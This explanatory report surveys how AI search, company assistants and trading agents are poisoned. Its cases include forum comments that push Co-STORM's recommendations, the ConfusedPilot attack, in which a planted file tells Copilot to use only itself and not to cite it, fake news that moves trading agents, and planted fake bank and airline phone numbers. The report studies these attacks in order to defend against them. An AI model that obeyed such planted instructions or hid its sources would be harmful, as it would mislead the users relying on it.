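The simplest defence is to exclude user-generated content. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight platforms that host such content, the average number of pages Co-STORM used per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and it did not run extra searches to replace the blocked pages. The average quality score for its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source diversity fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

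The researchers conclude that blocking forums degrades reports, but their measurements show only a slight loss. They argue that the scores mainly reflect how well the language model writes and may not capture the value of first-hand experience. That is plausible for a question about what cancelling a subscription is like, but they did not ask readers to compare the reports. An attacker can also still use a personal website or a forum that is not on the blocklist.

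An operator could instead screen what the agent retrieves. Using a language model to check every result would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61%, compared with 7% to 11% for checking only user-generated content. The researchers calculated these increases but did not measure how many planted comments such a check would catch. The check would also have to avoid rejecting honest recommendations.

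They tested whether perplexity and two similar measures could tell 300 altered snippets from 300 ordinary ones. The best had an AUROC of 0.675, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The planted text was also more fluent than ordinary forum posts, so a filter that removed awkward writing would mostly remove posts by genuine users.

The remaining approach is to check the finished report. Zhang and colleagues compared each poisoned report with a clean report on the same question and found the two very similar, with an average score of 0.86 for Co-STORM, compared with 0.72 for clean reports on different questions within a topic. This comparison makes the poisoned reports look especially normal, because reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different ones. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline. Even so, a one-sentence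 recommendation changes so little of a long report that overall similarity is unlikely to reveal it.

An agent could also check whether an independent source mentions a product before recommending it. This check might have caught Sol Azteca, which existed only in the planted text. It would help less against a real company with a website and several paid reviews, and it could exclude a good restaurant that opened last month. Zhang told 404 Media that the problem is more for AI companies to solve than for Reddit or Wikipedia, but that there is "no easy fix".

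### Earlier research on product rankings

Most research on manipulating AI recommendations studies what happens after a page has been retrieved. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, for example, showed that a page's content can bias a language model towards the attacker's products. Zhang and colleagues object that this work did not examine which sources the systems use in practice, or whether an attacker could poison them.

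Newer benchmarks still mainly test the generation condition. In *GEO-Bench* (2026), the recommendation system receives a fixed list of products, and the attacker adds up to 60 words to one product's description to move it to first place. The added words must read like ordinary sales copy. A second language model judges whether a description is written to influence an AI system instead of informing a buyer. This setting resembles an online shop, where sellers write their own descriptions and the shop's assistant reads all of them.

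*SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 ways to rewrite seller-controlled sources across 600 recommendation cases. The attacks targeted flawed products, so a successful one gave the buyer a worse recommendation as well as giving the seller more publicity. They raised the rate at which these products entered the recommendations by up to 83.2 percentage points.

That figure is much higher than Co-STORM's 31%, but it is a maximum and assumes that the agent has already retrieved the seller's text. Co-STORM's 50.6% after exposure is a closer comparison. A text that raised the recommendation rate from 0% to 83% once retrieved would succeed only about 8% of the time if agents retrieved it for one question in ten.

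A seller controls an entire product description and can keep it online indefinitely, while a forum user controls one comment that moderators can remove. But the comment appears on a page that already ranks well and looks independent of the seller.

### Companies that pay for recommendations

By 2026, companies were selling the manipulation of AI recommendations as a service. Mint's *How businesses are manipulating ChatGPT results* reports that more small and midsize businesses are paying for favourable mentions in chatbots. Much of this may be ordinary marketing under the businesses' own names. OpenAI told the newspaper that it tries to detect and disrupt sources that lack credibility or may be part of covert influence campaigns. Google said its AI search relies on ranking systems with years of protection against spam.

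In March 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer-rights programme broadcast a demonstration in which an industry insider invented a fitness wristband with impossible features and used software to generate more than ten fake articles about it (Caixin Global, 2026). Within days, two AI models ranked the wristband highly. Because the product was imaginary, no genuine reviews contradicted the articles, but it still had to compete with real brands for a place in the recommendations.

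One seller in the programme claimed that it could put a client among the top three results on almost any AI platform and that it had served more than 200 clients in a year (CGTN, 2026). Some sellers also offered to spread false information about competitors. The programme did not establish how often these services work, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

Companies can buy similar services to influence investors. A GEO executive told Caixin Global that listed companies, their public relations firms and GEO vendors meet before earnings announcements to shape AI systems' answers. The vendors work out what investors are likely to ask, write material that supports the company's account and post it on platforms that AI systems use as sources. They charge roughly 50,000 yuan a quarter and guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask AI about the results will see the company's account.

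That guarantee is far above the success rates in the Cornell simulations. It may be realistic for a small company, because few independent writers may cover its results and the vendor can post on many sites at once. But Caixin's source works in the industry and gives no measurements for the claim.

Some companies use prompt injection instead of forum comments to influence AI assistants' recommendations. They hide instructions in links and buttons, such as one offering to summarise an article, and the assistant stores the instruction in its memory. Search Engine Journal's *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* reports that Microsoft found more than 50 such attempts by 31 companies in 60 days. This method requires the user to click something, whereas a forum comment can affect people who have never visited the forum.

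The Chinese trade continued after the broadcast. According to Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), sellers now use terms such as "source management" instead of promising to influence a model's answers. Many buyers are smaller brands, or sell health products and cosmetics with high profit margins. To show that the service worked, a seller asks an AI system a question before and after the campaign and checks whether the brand now appears. Clients also want the brand to appear consistently when users word the question differently. The before-and-after check is weak evidence, because answers vary from run to run and a brand may appear by chance. Checking different wordings is closer to what Zhang and colleagues measured, though a fair test would also need repeated answers from before the campaign.

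## False figures in a company's own document store

In this attack, an employee, a contractor or an outsider who has taken over an employee's account plants false figures to cause a bad business or investment decision, such as closing a profitable sales region. The attacker may only have to save a file to a shared drive to mislead the company's assistant, whereas someone who plants a comment on Reddit has to get past moderators and search engines. An insider also knows what the company's reports look like and what its managers ask about. There may be few other documents to contradict the planted one, because a company often has only one current report on a quarter's sales.

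### A fake sales report in Microsoft 365 Copilot

RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this attacker on Copilot for Microsoft 365, which answers employees' questions from their company's files, in *ConfusedPilot*. The title refers to the "confused deputy", a long-standing computer security problem in which someone tricks a program into doing something that the program has permission to do but they don't.

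The attacker could create a file on the company's shared drive and make it available to colleagues and Copilot. The attacker could not type into a colleague's chat or alter the model, and did not need access to the colleague's other documents.

In the researchers' example, a sales manager at a fictional clothing company reports that fleece jacket sales are up in all three parts of a region, with sales in the north up 65% to $11.1 million, and recommends expanding. A saleswoman who wants the company to pull out writes a rival report, in which she claims that sales in the north fell 65% to $1.1 million and recommends closing the operation. An executive then asks Copilot how the jackets are selling.

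The false report failed on its own because Copilot summarised and linked to both documents, so the executive would probably have noticed the contradiction. When the saleswoman added a sentence telling Copilot to use only her report, it gave the false figures and left out the real ones. When she also added an instruction not to cite the document, Copilot dropped the link to her file. When she labelled the content confidential, Copilot refused to answer the question, although the genuine report was still in the store.

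These attacks rely on commands, so they are prompt injection under the narrower definition. RoyChowdhury and colleagues name only one Microsoft defence, Prompt Shield, which checks prompts and retrieved documents for attacks. They warn that such detectors miss some attacks and block some harmless requests. An attacker might also do without commands, as CorruptRAG does, and so get past most of these detectors.

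The experiments measured how quickly the attacks took effect, not how often they worked. Copilot's answer changed after 74 seconds with one planted file and 100 genuine ones on the same subject, and after 336 seconds with five planted files and 500 genuine ones. These figures date from 2024 and may not describe Copilot today. The researchers may also have had a commercial interest, since Mohit Tiwari, who supervised the work, is chief executive of the security company Symmetry Systems, according to the company's own account, also titled *ConfusedPilot* (Mandy, 2024).

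### What remains after the attacker deletes the file

Copilot searched an index of the company's files, and the index took time to reflect changes. An attacker could therefore delete the false report and leave the executive with a wrong answer and a dead link. Copilot kept using the false figures for about 42 seconds after the attacker deleted the file, or 74 seconds if the attacker removed only the false passage. Genuine information lasted longer, roughly two and a half to three minutes, which matters more for leaks than for poisoning.

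A 42-second window matters only if an executive happens to ask during it. Copies are a more lasting problem. If the executive pastes the false figures into a memo, Copilot can later retrieve the memo, even after the attacker deletes the original, and colleagues may trust the figures because they trust the memo's author. RoyChowdhury and colleagues showed that attacks could build on one another in this way, but they did not measure how far a false figure would spread through a real company.

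### Three false documents against five genuine ones

A developer who posts as aminerj made a RAG system report false company financials without any command to ignore other documents. The developer describes the test in *Document poisoning in RAG systems*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News. The test ran on an ordinary computer with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and ChromaDB, which stores texts and searches them by their vectors.

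The attacker added three documents to a store of five genuine ones. The added documents described the company's true figure of $24.7 million as a known error and replaced it with $8.3 million, citing approval by the finance chief and the board. The system gave the false figure 95% of the time, even though the model had also received the genuine document. That document was a plain summary with nothing to show who had approved it.

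The developer calls this the attacker's best case, since three of the store's eight documents were planted. One commenter objected that the system had worked as intended. Another argued that the attack was not new, because a person who read the five original documents and then the three planted ones could make the same mistake. The developer agreed that it was not new, but replied that a human reviewer would probably notice the inconsistency and ask questions, whereas the system answers hundreds of queries a day without any such check.

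The most effective single defence compared the vectors of new documents with one another and with those already in the store. It cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 20%, while stricter instructions to the model cut it only to 85%. According to a summary on the programming site daily.dev, filtering the text of incoming documents had no effect, and all five defences together cut the rate to 10%.

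The vector check looks for several similar documents that arrive together and refer to each other. An attacker who adds only one document, as in CorruptRAG, would not leave that pattern. Another commenter pointed out that genuine documents often overlap too, so the check could flag many of them in a large store.

### Trading agents that read false news

Investors also use AI systems that read news and company reports, and the *MIRAGE* tests showed that one falsified financial report can mislead such a system. A trading agent also places orders based on what it reads. Robinhood and some other brokers now let customers connect such agents to their accounts.

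In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) built a simple trading agent on GPT-4o-mini. It receives prices, technical indicators and news about a stock, then decides whether to buy, sell or hold. The attacker can post text publicly but cannot see the agent's model or instructions. The researchers added the false items to the agent's input themselves, so they did not test whether a real news feed would pick them up. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the agent's action or the size of its order.

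Across 15 US stocks, false information succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 14% for planted commands. Two items of about 30 words succeeded in every run on every stock. One reported a chief executive's arrest, and the other reported the resignation of a finance chief who had admitted inflating revenue. Removing the named source or the urgent wording from the arrest report cut its success rate from 100% to 0%. The agent apparently responded more to signs of credibility than to the claim itself, although this comparison used one stock and five runs per wording.

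A fake panel of technical indicators changed 91% of the agent's decisions to hold, but only 12% of its decisions to buy when the real indicators supported buying. Across five stocks, attacks succeeded 70% of the time when the agent was set to trade aggressively and 28% when it was set to trade conservatively.

Adding up to 240 other headlines did not protect the agent, but these were general market news, so none contradicted the false report. Wang and Saxena have not yet tested whether genuine coverage of the same company would help, as correct texts did against PoisonedRAG.

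More capable models resisted some attacks but not others. In a test on five stocks, the two strongest false reports changed 100% of decisions by GPT-4o-mini, 93% by GPT-4o and 43% by GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025. The arrest report did not change GPT-5's decisions on the two stocks it did not own, but often reversed its decisions on the three it did. Labeling a false item as adversarial in a test can also make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the item carried such a label, but changed it 46% of the time when the same text appeared as an ordinary headline.

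The most effective defence divided the work among several copies of the model. Three analysed the stock from different angles, another combined their assessments, and a final one made the trade. This reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 9%. When the analysts debated one another, the rate was 74%, because they tended to agree on the false story.

### What the false news cost

A changed decision doesn't necessarily lose money. Wang and Saxena therefore ran their agent on two months of real prices for six stocks, with $10,000 of its owner's money and $10,000 of borrowed money. A single false item made little difference on average, so they also tested repeated attacks.

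In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026), the attacker is someone who can alter real headlines, such as a rogue editor. They either add hidden text that reverses a headline's tone or replace letters in a company's name with identical-looking ones, so that the system fails to match the headline to the stock. In *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025), the attacker replaces news and social media posts about selected stocks with invented stories.

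| Study | Attack | Simulated period | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Repeated false bad news | 2 months | $309 less on average |
| Wang and Saxena | Repeated false good news | 2 months | $1,309 more on average |
| Rizvani and colleagues | Altered headlines on one day | 14 months | Cumulative returns about 3.5% lower on average |
| Yan and colleagues | Invented news and social media posts | 1 month | Return of 5.26% instead of 11.59% |

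False good news made the agent buy while prices were rising, which made its owner richer. The chipmaker Micron gained $4,904 and accounts for much of the average. The attack also increased the largest fall from the account's peak value by an average of 7.9 percentage points, so the owner took on more risk without choosing to.

The largest loss Rizvani and colleagues measured was 17.7 percentage points of annual return, far above the average effect. On average, the system still made a profit after the attack, so its owner might not have noticed the attack. In the test by Yan and colleagues, the agent also made money under attack, but less than the 7.81% it earned with no news. An agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps returned 5.83% under the same attack, which the researchers describe as close to its normal result. This agent also spread its money more widely, which limited the damage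 from any one false story.

Other studies measure errors but not how much an investor would lose from them. In *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) misled financial language models 93.4% of the time by rewording text while keeping it natural.

### A false report of bankruptcy

A false report that a company faces bankruptcy, one of the harms Zou and colleagues name, could mislead an individual investor and also move the share price. To profit, the attacker would need capital and a brokerage account to bet on a fall before the report appeared. Enough investors or agents would then have to sell before the company denied the story.

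Wang and Saxena estimate that each deceived agent would trade about $16,000 of shares, moving the price enough to earn an attacker who traded first roughly $10. The attacker would need about 1,000 such agents to make $10,000. The estimate assumes a thinly traded stock, and the gain per agent would be smaller for a large company. However, many orders within a few seconds could move the price by more than the sum of their individual effects.

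Wang and Saxena compared 22 kinds of event, none of which was a bankruptcy, and their results for other bad news varied widely. The arrest report changed every decision, but reports of disappointing earnings changed only 22% of decisions. Bad news often had no effect on an agent that owned no shares, because it was already staying out of the stock.

Official records make a false bankruptcy easier to check than most rumours. A real bankruptcy produces court papers, and a listed US company also reports it through EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's public filing system. Someone who can only post on social media cannot create those records. Wang and Saxena suggest that agents could act only on claims backed by evidence such as an EDGAR filing number. But genuine news can break before a filing appears, and an agent that waits for the filing loses the speed that attracts traders.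 Wang and Saxena also suggest limiting how much any one unconfirmed report can change a portfolio, which would reduce losses even if the agent treated a false report as true.

Filings provide less protection against a rumour that a company is about to fail, because the absence of a filing does not disprove the rumour. They are also of little use for checking a private supplier that does not file with EDGAR. A planted false report that such a supplier is insolvent could lead a purchasing manager to cancel a sound contract.

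In at least one documented case, a false bankruptcy report moved a share price, apparently by accident. In September 2008, an old article about United Airlines' 2002 bankruptcy resurfaced online, and traders mistook it for current news. The parent company's shares lost about three-quarters of their value before Nasdaq halted trading, then recovered most of the loss that day.

In April 2013, a hacking group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost $136 billion in value within three minutes, according to Wang and Saxena. Rizvani and colleagues also cite the Emulex hoax of 2000, in which a fake press release drove down a technology company's shares. Both hoaxes reached investors through established news channels, which an attacker with an ordinary social media account would not control.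 They also predate trading agents built on language models, so they show how markets can react to false news but not how such agents would.

### Where access controls fail

A company can decide who writes to its own document store, a control that doesn't exist on the open web. It could let only the finance department add official sales figures and have the assistant answer sales questions from those files alone. This would have kept the saleswoman's report out of Copilot's answer.

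Ordinary file permissions can stop an employee from opening a confidential document, but they may not stop an employee who is allowed to share files from sharing a false one. RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested an attacker who could open only half of the 500 genuine documents on a subject. The attack still worked with five planted files, though it took 587 seconds instead of 336. In aminerj's test, access controls reduced the success rate far less than the vector check did, according to daily.dev.

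Some people have write access that nobody meant to give them. As aminerj points out, a system may automatically copy in wiki pages, customers' support tickets or material from outside websites. A customer could then add text to the store without breaking into anything. Recording each document's author helps investigators, but a file added from a stolen account would be listed under a trusted employee's name.

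File permissions also don't stop the instructions that some companies hide in links and buttons to plant in an assistant's memory. In an illustrative scenario from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks such a button on a blog post. Weeks later, the assistant recommends the cloud provider named in the hidden instruction, and the finance chief's company signs a contract worth millions with that provider.

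Even a document store that no attacker can reach may contain false figures. The developer behind the financial demonstration considers outdated and contradictory documents a more common problem than deliberate poisoning. A forecast approved last year and legitimately added by its author can mislead an assistant much as a planted report can.

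## Fake bank and airline contact details planted for AI assistants

A false customer service number can cost someone money within minutes, because the person who dials it is already talking to the fraudster. In September 2026, the security company Vigilance Security described a campaign that plants fake phone numbers, email addresses and login pages for AI search to find, and named it Dark Sourcery. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), a Russian-language article from Israel, reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews sometimes present these as a company's real contact details, although nobody has broken into the models.

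### The scale of the campaign

Vigilance's detection system found attacks on 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Emirates, Airbnb, Chase and Wells Fargo, according to the Israeli business newspaper Globes. Thousands of new posts appear every day on university and government websites and on social networks. Kurir's Serbian article *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* adds that the researchers found tens of thousands of pages in all, some offering fake software updates.

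The researchers called some of the numbers. The people who answered offered to help with a flight booking or a bank account, and could then ask for the caller's card details. Some call centres offer to do what the customer wants but charge far more than the airline or bank would. A customer who gets a new ticket may never realise they called the wrong company, so complaints would probably understate the number of victims.

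The 374 figure counts the brands that fraudsters impersonated. It does not show how many of those brands had a false phone number given out by an AI tool. The Italian technology site ilSoftware.it points out that the count comes from Vigilance's own research and is not an independent census. Vigilance also sells security services, which gives it a reason to present the threat as large.

Nobody knows how many people have lost money. The published accounts also don't include the attack success rate, which here means how often an AI tool returns a false phone number. Laboratory studies almost always report this rate. Without it, it is unclear whether the campaign produces false answers every minute or only occasionally.

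### One short fact and a predictable question

As in PoisonedRAG, the attacker wants the assistant to give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. The question is easy to predict, because most people looking for an airline's number type its name and something like "customer service number". Like a state-aligned publisher, the attacker has no inside knowledge of the systems but can question public chatbots and publish any number of pages. The attacker cannot remove the company's own pages.

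A model has very little basis for telling a fake phone number from a real one. An invented bankruptcy may conflict with other information the model has about a company, but one string of digits looks as plausible as another. A large airline also has several genuine numbers for different countries and services, so a page listing another doesn't obviously contradict the rest.

Companies sometimes make the attack easier by being hard to reach. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes how Marcia Hannon tried to change a Swiss International Air Lines booking for six travellers in their 70s and 80s. The number on their tickets was disconnected, and the chat on the airline's website had 47 people ahead of her. She found no other contact details there, so she searched Google and called the number it displayed, where someone answered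 immediately. An airline that doesn't make a working number easy to find leaves a data void that fraudsters have an incentive to fill.

People who look for these numbers are often in a hurry. Graphika, a company that studies online manipulation, found fake support numbers for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App in ordinary search results, aimed at people trying to report a fraud. Someone who has just lost money may readily give account details to a person who offers to recover it.

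A fraudster who takes thousands of dollars from one caller could profit with a success rate far below the 22% to 37% that forum comments achieved in simulations.

### Repetition and takedowns

The Scottish bank RBS tells its customers that scammers fill the web with a fake number. Repetition makes it more likely that an AI search tool will retrieve a page containing the number, however the user words the question. It also makes it more likely that several of the retrieved pages agree, and PoisonedRAG succeeded more often with each additional poisoned text that the model read. RBS's own explanation, that AI tools treat the most frequent answer as the most likely to be true, is too simple because AI search reads only the pages that its retriever selects.

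Posting the number on different kinds of site makes the agreement between pages look more convincing. According to ilSoftware.it, Ariel Simon, Vigilance's vice president of research, told the security publication Dark Reading that the fraudsters combine university and institutional sites with forums, social networks and reviews. A system that prioritizes authoritative sources may then find the number on a university's website, while one that looks for wide agreement finds it on a dozen forums. The same fraudsters may have written all of these pages, but a model that reads them together has no easy way to detect that they aren't independent.

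In Mochizuki and Noguchi's study of political answers, universities and governments had the highest barrier to outside content. But according to Couch-Friedman, fraudsters hack the websites of universities, charities, museums and government bodies and publish PDFs that the sites' administrators cannot see. If an AI company gave such sites extra weight to keep out spam, it would also give extra weight to these PDFs.

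The Pravda network also publishes in bulk, but chatbots in one audit cited it only on obscure subjects. Contact details may be easier to poison by volume because few pages other than the company's own are likely to list them. However, Vigilance has not published a controlled comparison, so how much repetition contributed to this campaign can only be inferred.

Repetition also slows the removal of false numbers, because each site has its own administrator, who must first discover a page that the intruders have hidden. AARP, a US organisation for older people, describes scam message boards on hacked government sites that visitors can reach only from search results. Even after an administrator deletes a page, copies on sites such as the Internet Archive can still supply the number to AI tools. Deleting pages one at a time cannot keep up with thousands of new posts a day. Globes concludes that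 individual takedowns are futile, though that may go too far, since each deletion leaves the genuine number with slightly less competition.

A telephone company could do more by disconnecting the number, which would make every copy of it harmless at once. The fraudsters would then need a new number and new pages to advertise it.

### Confirmation from other sources

Nine months earlier, another security company, Aurascape (2025), had reported the same pattern, with attackers planting false airline numbers on hacked government and university sites, WordPress blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. iDrop News' *FBI Says ‘Take a Beat’ — And Don’t Trust AI Search for Numbers* gives examples from Aurascape's research. The AI search engine Perplexity returned fraudulent numbers when asked for the official Emirates and British Airways reservation numbers. Google's AI Overview listed several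 false Emirates numbers. These examples show that the attack can work on commercial products, but they are too few to estimate how often it succeeds, and Aurascape has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells AI security.

Evidence from Couch-Friedman, who founded the advocacy group Consumer Rescue and writes a column for the travel website The Points Guy, is more independent. She reports that Google's AI Overview and AI Mode present scam numbers as the official numbers for many major travel companies, and that she regularly helps travellers who have lost thousands of dollars after calling a number Google recommended.

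Individual cases are harder to trace to an AI answer. Hannon, for example, could have found the number she called in an ordinary search result. The fake agent she spoke to emailed her a form with the Swiss logo, and after she signed it, an unrelated merchant charged her card $4,500. American Express had already flagged the payment as suspicious.

RBS describes a customer of another company who asked an AI tool how to get a refund and received a phone number and a script for the call. The people who answered took the customer's name and address, then asked for a bank routing number. They could not explain why they needed it, and the customer hung up. RBS attributes the phone number to poisoned web pages but does not name the tool or any of the pages.

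Official warnings mostly concern ordinary search. The FTC (2025), the US consumer protection agency, tells people not to assume that a phone number in search results is genuine. It suggests scrolling past the advertisements to the unpaid results to find the right website or contact details. This helps against fraudulent advertisements but not against a planted PDF, which appears among the unpaid results. The agency's other suggestions, to type in a known web address or call the number on a bill, avoid both problems.

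Crime statistics don't isolate the problem either. IC3, the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime, ranks technical and customer support fraud third by losses in 2025, behind investment fraud at $8.6 billion and business email fraud at $3 billion, but the support fraud category includes scams that have nothing to do with AI. Fake support numbers also long predate chatbots, and Gizmodo notes that con artists have planted them in Google Search for years. With AI search, though, the user may see one number, stated confidently, without the page it came from or the other results.

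### Replies from Google, OpenAI and the impersonated companies

Vigilance's researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI, and the published accounts of the companies' replies come from the researchers themselves. Google said misleading AI-generated information was "out of scope" for its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays outsiders who find security flaws. OpenAI closed the report because the findings were "not reproducible", since a language model's answers vary from one query to the next. Most of the impersonated companies that the researchers contacted replied that the problem was not theirs to solve because nobody had breached their systems.

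Google's reply is reasonable as a rule about rewards. A bounty programme works best for specific flaws that engineers can fix, and here the software worked as intended but used bad material. Paying for reports of false answers could also invite abuse, because anyone could plant a page, wait for an AI Overview to repeat it and claim the money.

The rule does not determine who at Google should deal with the problem. The company's spam policy has explicitly covered attempts to manipulate AI answers since May 2026, and Google told WIRED that its anti-spam protections keep scams out of AI Overviews, according to Moneywise's *AI search summaries can scam you without warning*. Couch-Friedman's cases suggest that these protections miss some scams. The classification also differs from that of security bodies NIST and MITRE, which both include knowledge-base poisoning in their catalogues of attacks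 on AI systems, whether or not the attacker breaks into anything.

Chatbot answers vary, as OpenAI points out, and an engineer who cannot reproduce a fault cannot easily confirm that a change has fixed it. An attack that fails most of the time can still harm many people. Suppose a chatbot gives a false phone number in 2% of its answers about an airline. A tester who asks ten times has only an 18% chance of seeing it, and would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance. If 10,000 customers ask the same question, about 200 will receive the false number.

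A better report would therefore state how many times the researchers asked each question and how many answers contained a false number, so that OpenAI could repeat the measurement and compare the rates. OpenAI could also investigate the planted pages and their phone numbers directly, since these do not change from one query to the next. TechSpot's *PSA* reports that OpenAI previously removed copies of real shops' sites from its search index after a scam-checking service called Ask Silver found them in ChatGPT's answers.

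The impersonated companies are right that the fault lies outside their systems, but they could reduce the danger by publishing a working number where customers and search engines can find it. They are also well placed to notice false numbers because they know their own.

AI companies have a more direct defence for questions about contact details than for most others, because only the airline can say what its number is. An assistant could take them only from the airline's own website, and say that it found none if the site lists none. Hannon would still have had no one to call, but she would not have reached a fraudster. However, the assistant would have to identify the official site correctly, and some attackers specialise in copying such sites.

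### Fake download sites

Microsoft (2026) reported in May that criminals had imitated the websites of popular free programs, including HWMonitor and CrystalDiskInfo, which monitor a computer's hardware. Since March, it had identified more than 150 malicious domains linked to the campaign. People who install such programs often own powerful graphics cards, which the attackers wanted to use for mining cryptocurrency.

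The download contains the genuine program and a hidden file that installs ScreenConnect, a legitimate tool for controlling a computer remotely. The attackers then use ScreenConnect to install mining software, which stops when the owner is using the graphics card heavily. Microsoft warns that the attackers could later use the same access to steal data or deploy ransomware.

The attack resembles Dark Sourcery in most respects that matter to a threat model.

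| | Dark Sourcery | Fake download sites |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable question | What is this company's phone number? | Where can I download this program? |
| False answer | A phone number, email address or login page | A link to a copied website |
| Where the attacker publishes | Forums, reviews, PDFs, university and government sites | More than 150 malicious domains |
| Source of profit | Excessive fees or stolen card details | Cryptocurrency mined on the victim's computer |

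The evidence that AI tools played a part is weaker here. Most of Microsoft's account concerns manipulated search results. In April 2026, the company saw reports that chatbots had given users links to the malicious sites, and records on VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, listed chatbots as a possible source of visits. Microsoft says only that users "may have been directed" to the sites by chatbots. It includes one example of such an answer and says the example does not indicate a systemic problem with any AI service. Microsoft sells antivirus software and runs a chatbot, so it has commercial reasons to publicise the threat and to play down the chatbots' role.

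Once the AI tool has made its mistake, a malicious download is easier to stop than a fraudulent phone call because antivirus software can inspect the file. Microsoft says its own product detected and blocked activity from this campaign. With a phone call, the last safeguard may be the bank refusing the payment. Couch-Friedman says banks and card companies are becoming less willing to refund such payments.

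## Whether people believe and act on a manipulated answer

Someone who calls a fake airline number given by an AI tool has believed the answer and acted on it. Most attack papers examine only the tool's answer, so much of the evidence about how readers respond comes from experiments without poisoned text. People in these experiments usually accepted a chatbot's wrong answers to factual questions and often chose the products it promoted. In the largest field test, however, covert political arguments barely changed participants' opinions.

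### Two trials with poisoned answers

Chen and colleagues tested whether FlippedRAG, their attack on questions of opinion, also influenced readers. They compared 27 people who used a poisoned system with 27 in a control group. Participants rated their support for each proposal from 1 to 7.

| Subject | Attacker's side | Control group | Poisoned group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified organisms | For | 4.88 | 5.55 |
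| Corporate income tax | Against | 3.59 | 2.70 |
| Medical aid in dying | Against | 4.70 | 2.66 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise because the groups were small. For genetically modified organisms, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 1.3 points.

Gong and colleagues ran a similar trial of DiscourseFlip with 81 students in three groups. Two groups questioned a chatbot about Joe Biden and LeBron James and gave their opinions before and after. Opinions stayed largely stable in the group using a clean system. In the group using a poisoned one, 52% of students moved towards the attacker's side, and the average shift was about 23% of the scale.

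The third group used the poisoned system and judged whether someone had manipulated it. In the Biden test, 22% identified him as the target, 52% thought the manipulation concerned something else and 26% noticed nothing. In the James test, the figures were 7%, 41% and 52%. The researchers conclude that the attack is well camouflaged, yet about three-quarters of this group suspected manipulation in the Biden test. These participants were looking for manipulation, and no group judged clean answers, so it is unclear how many would also have suspected an unpoisoned system.

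### Eight weeks of covert argument

In both trials, the researchers chose the subject and participants had to read about it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, let the subject come up naturally. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

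Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The differences in the FlippedRAG trial were larger than either result, at about 0.6 to 1.2 standard deviations.

The covert figure depends on how often the policy came up and how persuasive the arguments were. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) call these the "receive" and "accept" steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Many people may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, and an experiment that makes everyone do so skips the first step.

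A poisoner faces the same problem, because a slanted answer about vegetarianism can influence only people who ask about it. The poisoner also needs the retriever to select the poisoned text, whereas the chatbot in this experiment was instructed to argue every time. Poisoned text would therefore probably have even less effect on average opinion. However, people who ask may be undecided, and so easier to influence than people who already hold the opposite view.

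Open persuasion may also work better because the model can argue more forcefully. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models were much more persuasive when instructed to argue for one side. An ordinary informational conversation with a politically slanted model made no detectable difference.

Some evidence suggests that covert slant can change people's views. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports on an experiment in which about 2,500 people consulted a slanted AI assistant while writing about issues such as the death penalty. Their views moved towards the assistant's position. Writing an argument may influence people more than reading one, so the result may not apply to someone who skims a search summary.

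AI search often gives a single written answer, which is usually less persuasive than a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found in a UK experiment that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points (41%) more than a fixed message from the same model, which implies that the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. If the 21-point effect of the openly persuasive conversation faded at the same rate, about 8 points would remain, still far more than the covert chatbot achieved.

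In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if laboratory results carried over to the real world, such persuasive technology should already have had visible effects, and finds no evidence of them. This is evidence against very large effects, but a one-point shift would be hard to detect among everything else that influences an election.

### Slanted shopping advice

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured choices instead of opinions. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, and the shop promoted these in different ways.

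Participants named the books they thought were promoted. The detection score in the table is the average share of those books that actually were. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page lists sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
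| Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

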